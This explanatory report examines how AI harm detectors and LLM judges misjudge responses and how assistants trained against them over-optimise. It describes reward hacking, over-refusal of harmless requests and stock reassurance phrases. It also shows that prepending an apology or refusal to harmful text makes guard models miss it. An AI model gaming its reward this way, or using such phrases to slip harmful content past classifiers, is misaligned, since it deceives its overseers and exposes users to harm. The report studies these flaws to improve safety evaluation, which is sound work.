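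The difference also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on the same human preference data with the same settings. Their experiments used one-word answers and didn't test judgements of harm, but Gemma-based reward models also ranked words about care higher than Llama-based ones did, and words about fairness and authority lower. Two developers who derive harm labels from different pretrained models may therefore get different labels, and without human labels they couldn't see where the models disagree with people.

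## Which surface features do these detectors mistake for harm or safety?

A harm detector that reacts to a response's wording instead of its content can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Refusal phrases have some of the largest measured effects. When researchers added an apology and a refusal to the start of harmful responses, one filter missed more than half of those it had caught before. Style, dialect and the order in which two responses appear can also change a verdict. Detectors trained on human harm labels make some of the same mistakes.

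### How a detector learns to look for refusals

Developers often take their examples of safe responses from safety-trained assistants and their harmful ones from models without safety training. The assistants usually refuse dangerous requests, so nearly all refusals in the resulting data are labelled safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) checked the training data for the moderation tool WildGuard. Of 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful".

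A preference model trained on pairs like these can predict most labels from the refusal alone, and then learns little else. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry loss, pairs whose labels the model already predicts barely change its scores. Once a refusal phrase leads the model to give the preferred response a 98% probability, the pair changes the scores only one twenty-fifth as much as it would at 50%.

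Suppose a detector gives a response 1 point if it contains a refusal and 0 points otherwise.

| Request | Better response | Worse response | Scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to poison a neighbour's dog | A refusal | Instructions | 1 and 0 | Right |
| How to kill a Python process | The command | A refusal | 0 and 1 | Wrong |
| How to poison a neighbour's dog | Advice on settling the dispute | An apology, then instructions | 0 and 1 | Wrong |

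When the choice is between a refusal and a full answer, this detector gets every pair right if the request is dangerous and every pair wrong if it is harmless. It would score 95% on a test with 95 dangerous requests and 5 harmless ones, and 50% on an even split.

Alarming words can mislead a detector too. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98. It gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

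### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models by inserting refusal phrases into harmful responses without changing anything else. The table gives results for five of the models on 282 harmful responses. The last two columns show the share of all 282 that a model caught originally but missed when at least one of three sentences was added at the start. The control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris," weren't refusals.

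| Guard model | Harm caught originally | Missed after a refusal phrase | Missed after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

A single phrase, "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", accounted for all of WildGuard's 37.7%. Without the apology, the figure was 21.4%. "I apologize" alone produced 7.1%, and "fulfill your request" produced none. WildGuard was therefore responding to the stated refusal, not merely to words common in refusals. On another test set, the three phrases changed WildGuard's verdict on 55% of harmful responses when placed at the start and 59% when placed at the end.

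The two Nemotron models were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Both were trained on Aegis2, which includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses. Besides refusing, these responses explain the danger, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere. This variety probably weakens the link between refusal and safety, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled.

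Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses about misinformation, self-harm and three other subjects. In one test, they paired each response with an otherwise identical copy that began with an apology and a refusal, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured it by 46. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

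Those figures exaggerate the practical effect, because even a slight preference can decide between two nearly identical texts. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared responses from two models and added the apology to every response from one. This changed that model's win rate by more than 2 points with nine of the 11 judges, and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo. A shift of that size could still reverse a close comparison between two models.

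### The same content in another style

Refusals are at least related to safety, but unrelated changes can also affect a verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels matched them at least 99% of the time for every style. Bullet points made the four judges slightly more accurate, news reports had mixed effects, and stories reduced accuracy the most.

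| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the judges missed more harm and raised fewer false alarms, so the story style seems to have pushed their verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the content was harmful. Each response accounts for two percentage points, so WildGuard missed five more harmful responses and HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more.

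Pinneri and Louizos measured how often ordinary paraphrases changed the verdicts of six guard models. Fewer than 1% of the responses that a model had confidently judged safe had a paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe. The higher figures are less reliable than they look because one reversal among several paraphrases was enough to count, and a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning.

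Some suspected weaknesses were minor. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened responses without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. Ending responses with a friendly offer of further help had an equally small effect. Adding a fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points, although the researchers had expected it to make responses look safer.

People can also exploit these weaknesses deliberately. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes judges as vulnerable to both manipulation and unfamiliar data.

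### Over-refusal and fixed ideas of harm

A detector that rewards refusals can also penalise good answers to harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a way to correct this in training by averaging two scores on harmless prompts, one from a general reward model and one from GPT-5-mini, which checks only for refusals. This rewards the assistant for answering, but the researchers must already know which prompts are harmless.

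Learning from users' reactions creates a related difficulty, since a user may complain about a refusal whether or not it was justified. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on such reactions, therefore adds a step in which a language model checks whether the assistant refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. Which refusals the reward model learns to score highly then depends partly on which requests the language model classifies as harmful.

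A judge may keep applying its usual standard of harm even when its instructions define harm differently. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered safety policies in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. One policy allowed any mention of self-harm and prohibited any mention of sexual content. Another prohibited any mention of a sensitive subject, even in a request for support. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies required changes to more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average.

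Removing the usual policy changed accuracy by no more than about two points. A judge can therefore seem to follow a written principle while actually applying standards from its training, and a test on familiar harms won't reveal the difference. A more extreme test prohibited only ball sports. Most judges handled this easily, but Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of verdicts wrong on text that was harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport.

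When the researchers left out any mention of safety and asked the judges to sort prompts into "class 1" and "class 2" under the same rules, the judges made more than twice as many of the changes that the altered policies required. This suggests that the judges could apply the rules, but that the words "safe" and "unsafe" led them back to their usual standards.

### Languages, dialects and specialist subjects

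Unfamiliar words can also cause judges to fail. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references that appeared after July 2024, around the training cutoff for many of the judges. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the other four languages did not consistently help, probably because the judges could already interpret most of them.

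Dialect can affect a score even when the meaning is clear. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) investigates whether reward models favour White Mainstream English over African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that most of the reward models it tested had an overall dialect preference, and that every one changed its preference with the topic. In one group of reward models, the average gap was 0.41 points in favour of standard English when training began from a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.19 points in favour of African American English when it began from an instruction-tuned version.

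The reward models scored words found only in the dialect higher than standard ones when the words appeared in isolation, so removing or replacing particular words is unlikely to fix the problem. These scores measure general quality, so they don't show how often dialect changes a judgment about harm. Chehbouni and colleagues' audit offers more direct evidence of unequal treatment, because their model's refusals of safe prompts depended heavily on which group the prompt mentioned.

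Technical writing presents a different risk, because instructions for making a dangerous chemical may contain no alarming words and resemble a textbook. The style tests above don't isolate this problem. Pinneri and Louizos included legal language among four unfamiliar styles, but combined its results with those for Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk. A better test would pair harmful and harmless technical answers on the same subject, with similar vocabulary and length, and have specialists label them.

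### Detectors trained on human labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model before and after training on Anthropic's 2022 human preference dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features, such as harmlessness, refusal and eloquence. The study then estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score when the others stayed the same.

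After training, a harmless conversation scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one, whereas before training it had scored 0.85 points less. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, and the model also rewarded refusals and a positive tone. The model had therefore learned something about harm from human labels, along with several features that often accompany harmless text.

The trained reward model still disagreed with people on 26% of the pairs, although these came from the dataset used to train it. On 8% of all pairs, it agreed with people before this training but not afterwards. Some of the disagreement is probably due to poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where it disagreed both times. This doesn't prove that the people were wrong, because both models could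 make the same mistake.

Revel and colleagues then had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. Agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are much smaller than those of refusal phrases on WildGuard, but the tests differ too much to conclude that human labels make a detector more robust. A fair comparison would require training the same model once on human labels and once on AI labels for the same responses, then adding the same refusal phrases to the test items.

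### Self-preference and inherited values

A detector can become sensitive to refusals and tone through any training data in which these features accompany the preferred label. Some errors, however, depend on using a language model as the judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the order of the two responses could shift win rates by up to 29 points, with Claude 3 Haiku strongly favouring the second. An ordinary preference model can't make this mistake directly, because it scores each response separately, but it can learn from labels affected by it. Judges can also be inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, even at a setting meant to remove randomness.

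A judge may also favour its own writing, an error called self-preference. Earlier studies found this in judgments of general quality, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant mention it only as a possible influence on their safety results and don't measure it. In *Constitutional AI*, the same assistant wrote both responses in each pair, so a general preference for that assistant's writing would affect both about equally. The risk of bias is greater when a judge compares its own developer's model with a competitor's.

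Values carried over from pretraining also affect human-labelled detectors. Christian and colleagues tested how many human preferences it takes to remove the differences between Llama and Gemma reward models. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. In a separate dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences to remove most of the gap. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both families after that many.

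Another pair of reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the original model's abilities. Human labels can therefore reduce inherited differences, though not always by much. A pretrained judge that isn't trained on human labels has no comparable correction, and a preference model trained on the judge's labels may learn the judge's values in addition to those it inherits from its own original model.

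### Remedies and their measured effects

Combining several judges helps when they err in different ways. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in a panel that decided by majority vote. The panel was much less sensitive to irrelevant changes than individual judges generally were, but apologies and response order still affected it. The members' own biases help explain this. Claude favoured the second response and Llama the first, so their order biases could partly cancel out, but both favoured apologies, and two of the three votes made a majority. A simpler remedy for order bias alone is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did.

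Having a detector reason before it judges doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Both GuardReasoner models write out their reasoning, yet refusal phrases made them miss 16% to 22% of harmful responses. Only one of the two Nemotron models reasons, but their results were almost the same. The training data seems to have mattered more than the reasoning in these tests.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by disabling the internal components of guard models that contributed most to the mistake. They identified these components using 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had changed a correct verdict. Across seven models, they disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. The average share of harmful responses missed because of an opening refusal phrase fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's share fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while the GuardReasoner models improved less.

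Disabling components had drawbacks for some models. After this change, Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of ordinary harmful responses, up from 64%, but its reported scores imply that the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. The method also requires known harmful responses, so a developer without harm labels would need another way to identify them.

Pinneri and Louizos offer a remedy that needs no new human labels. They score several paraphrases of a response, choose one target score for the whole group, and train the guard model to give every paraphrase that score. Using the average as the target made the models more consistent partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. The researchers instead chose a lower target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, and a higher one when a few scored much less safe.

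Consistency training cut the average rate of reversed verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the model, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose slightly for five of the six models. The improvement didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar styles. For the larger Llama Guard model, reversals of confident "unsafe" verdicts fell from 58% to 37%, but reversals of confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6% to 10%. Reversals of confident "safe" verdicts also rose for IBM's larger Granite Guardian model, from 19% to 27%. Consistency training also can't correct a model that misjudges every paraphrase in the same way.

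Matching the style of the two responses in each training pair would address the cause more directly. Suppose a refusal phrase adds 3 points to a preference model's score. If only the safer response contains the phrase, those points help the model predict the label. If both responses contain it, the points cancel out in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model has to use some other difference to lower its loss. A developer could add the same refusal to both responses or remove it from both, and also include harmless requests for which refusing is the worse choice. The Aegis2 results suggest that more varied safe responses help, but they don't measure the effect of matching pairs.

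## What happens when a model is trained against such a detector?

An assistant trained to score highly with a harm detector tends to learn responses that the detector wrongly rates as good. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. In 2022, over-trained assistants at Anthropic scolded users or comforted them with stock phrases. Retraining the detector on the assistant's latest responses reduces the problem, but it can't correct mistakes made by the judge that supplies the labels.

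### Choosing the best of many responses

Suppose a detector rates responses for harmlessness from 1 to 10. It gives every harmless response a 9 and 99% of harmful responses a 1, but it gives the other 1% a 10. On pairs with one harmless and one harmful response, its accuracy is 99%.

A developer can have the assistant write n candidate responses and send the user the one with the highest score. Among 100 harmful candidates, the chance that at least one gets a 10 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and that response will outscore every harmless one. The table shows the result when half of all candidates are harmful.

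| Candidates | Average score of the chosen response | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5% |
| 100 | 9.4 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 99% |

Choosing from ten candidates works well because there is nearly always a harmless one and rarely a harmful one that scores 10. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen responses keep scoring higher but get worse. The detector is unchanged and would still get 99% on the original test.

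Reinforcement learning can have the same effect more gradually. The assistant produces a huge number of responses during training, and each high score makes similar responses more likely, so a rare detector mistake can become common. A test set collected before training contains few examples of that mistake.

Developers usually subtract a penalty as the assistant moves away from its starting point:

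reward = score − λ × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities for its responses have moved from the original model's. In their paper on the helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001. D was typically below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points, which changes a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5% at most. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They found that for much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of D, so doubling the gain meant roughly quadrupling D.

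### Two preference models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues tested when an assistant starts to exploit a detector's mistakes. They split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half, then trained assistants against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust. Assistants trained against small ones eventually scored badly on a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

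The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes similar experiments that used a separate reference model and measured the gap between the two scores, both for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of n responses.

A developer could use the split-data test to decide when to stop training, since it needs no new labels. But it detects only mistakes that the two preference models don't share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If crowdworkers prefer evasive responses, both halves of the data contain that preference. The same problem arises when a single AI judge labels both halves, because a judge that favours apologies passes that bias to both preference models. Labels from a different judge or from people would make the test stricter.

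The researchers also had crowdworkers compare versions of an assistant from different points in training. The assistant improved, but by less than its preference model predicted. Some of this gap arose because the prediction used single responses to stored conversations, while the workers held whole conversations with the assistants. The gap therefore overstates how much the assistant had exploited the preference model.

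### Harsh replies and stock reassurance

Over-optimisation also happens with human harm labels. At an earlier stage of the same project, many assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that an assistant's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the red-team data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

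The AI labels in *Constitutional AI* led to similar behaviour. Bai and colleagues report that over-trained assistants could respond too harshly to harmful prompts, or add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant correctly rejected the idea, then added that it was normal to wonder and that the user was worthy of respect.

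A judge might reasonably prefer such a phrase in a single conversation, but if it raises the score even slightly on nearly every red-team prompt, training will add it to nearly every reply.

Using principles that discourage over-reaction, choosing randomly among 16 principles, and using soft or clamped labels all seemed to help. However, the researchers judged these changes mainly by reading the assistants' responses, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

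More principles may not always help. In the earlier critique-and-revision stage, the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the revised responses. *C3AI* (2025) reports an effective constitution that used only 15 of the 58 original principles.

### Training on helpfulness alone

An assistant can also become more harmful when the preference model does not account for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues generated 256 responses to each of 64 red-team prompts at different points in training. On their automated harmfulness score, the helpful-only assistant became more harmful as training went on, unlike the assistants trained with human or AI harm labels.

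The researchers think the helpful-only assistant was becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. This is consistent with the below-chance accuracy of Anthropic's helpfulness-only preference models. A preference model trained on data such as HelpSteer2 might have a different effect, since it scored well on safety, but we can't tell from its accuracy on a fixed test.

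### Constitutional AI on small open models

Anthropic's main experiments used a 52-billion-parameter model. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size. The model first learned to follow instructions, then critiqued and revised its own answers to red-team prompts. Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the revised conversations. The resulting assistant wrote pairs of responses, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one in each pair using Anthropic's principles. Zhang then trained the assistant on 5,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate preference model.

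The table compares the finished assistant with the model that had only learned to follow instructions. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and MT-Bench scores answers to two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

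Successful attacks fell by 41% in relative terms, and the average MT-Bench score fell by about 10%. Zhang suggests that the assistant became less helpful because it declined toxic questions. But MT-Bench mostly covers ordinary subjects such as writing, mathematics and code, and nearly all the drop in score was in the second turn, so refusals may not be the main reason.

Another possible reason is that the assistant sometimes collapsed into repetition, ending a response by wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers used for training. The collapse is therefore not evidence that the assistant was exploiting GPT-4o's mistakes. Zhang concludes that small models may be poor at improving themselves, but didn't try cleaning the data or testing a larger model. GPT-4o's labels probably reflected earlier human judgements about harm, because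 it had already had safety training.

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only critique and revision, without further training. They suppressed refusals in four assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing one direction from each assistant's activations. Each assistant then answered 90 harmful prompts, critiqued its answers and rewrote them. The two Llama-based assistants improved most, and one of them, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, eliminated harmful content in several categories. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved little.

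Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The ordinary Llama assistant often recognised the problem but only added a warning to the dangerous content. If a developer automatically labelled every revision as the better response, training on the resulting pairs could reward useless warnings or more polished harmful answers.

Removing refusals may also have damaged some assistants' judgement. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday morality fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, because it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. It still scored 77.4% on multiple-choice questions about ethics, down from 85.4%. The poor critiques are therefore weak evidence about what an unmodified Qwen model could do.

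### When the model is its own judge

In the methods above, the judge usually stays the same while the assistant changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained one model to do both jobs. They started with Llama 2 70B, 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. They kept a scoring example only if it agreed with human rankings. The model then repeated these steps:

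1. It wrote four responses to each new prompt.
2. It scored each response out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. It trained on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which produced the next version of the model.

The judge's accuracy in the table is its agreement with human rankings. GPT-4 decided the win rates.

| Version | Judge's pairwise accuracy | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average length of responses (first version = 1) |
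|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 |

The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later versions had a larger advantage over a baseline. The loop therefore seems to have improved the responses, although they more than doubled in length. The judge's three-point gain is less certain because the test had only 541 examples.

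None of this shows that the model became safer. The scoring instructions covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, so clear and complete instructions for poisoning someone could earn full marks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that later versions might catch harder safety problems, but they ran no safety tests and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

The effect of a small bias can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose 10% of responses contain a stock phrase unrelated to quality, and the judge always prefers a response with the phrase to one without it. In each round, the model writes two responses per prompt and learns to imitate the winners. Over four rounds, the share of responses with the phrase rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57% and then 81%. If the judge is right about 90% of the pairs that the phrase doesn't decide, its overall accuracy falls from 83% on the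 original responses to 70% on those written after three rounds. Its accuracy falls because the same bias now affects many more pairs.

Experiments on tasks other than judging harm have found similar patterns. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that models overrated their own revised work and that this bias grew over repeated rounds. In a ten-round translation test, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini rated their work as having improved more than a separate quality measure indicated. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which a judge's score could keep rising while true quality fell, even without training.

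A judge can also exploit the measure used to train it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a judge for writing critiques similar to people's. One version learned to write far too many critiques, and another repeated the same one. The second version's reward for its critiques rose, but its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the model that measured similarity to check for repetition first.

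In their experiment with self-labelled comparisons, Wen and colleagues avoided this kind of repeated loop by producing all the labels before training the assistant. The assistant could still have exploited mistakes in the reward model trained on those labels.

### Refreshing the detector

A better detector doesn't remove the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They could reduce some simpler biases with little labelled data, but they had to identify them first. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes, from experiments in simple simulated environments, that reward hacking is a structural result of training capable models on imperfect measures.

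Developers can instead keep updating the detector. In 2022, Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week. They collected human comparisons of their latest assistants' responses, added them to the older data, then trained new preference models and assistants. In a controlled test with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in each training set, crowdworkers preferred the assistant whose set included responses from newer models. But the comparisons became harder to judge. The final preference model was 74% accurate on pairs from the original models and 67% on pairs from the updated ones.

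Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of updating in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels in place of people. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels and used it to train a small assistant. In the first round, the assistant's true score fell below zero when it moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at that distance.

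Combining the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the assistant from its original state each round also helped, because an over-optimised assistant was hard to repair. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them. The models were tiny by current standards, and Wolf and colleagues measured general quality, so the results may not carry over directly to harm.

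The simulation also assumes that the labels are always correct. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues propose automating the updates by using an AI judge to label the assistant's newest responses. This could correct the preference model where it has failed to learn the judge's preferences, but it would not correct the judge's own mistakes. If the judge favours a stock phrase, each update will teach the new preference model to favour it too.

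Finding such mistakes requires an outside check on the judge that includes new responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned on a small set of examples agreed with the intended verdicts much less often outside that set. A developer who compared the judge's verdicts with people's only once, before training, could therefore miss the mistakes that the assistant later learns to exploit.
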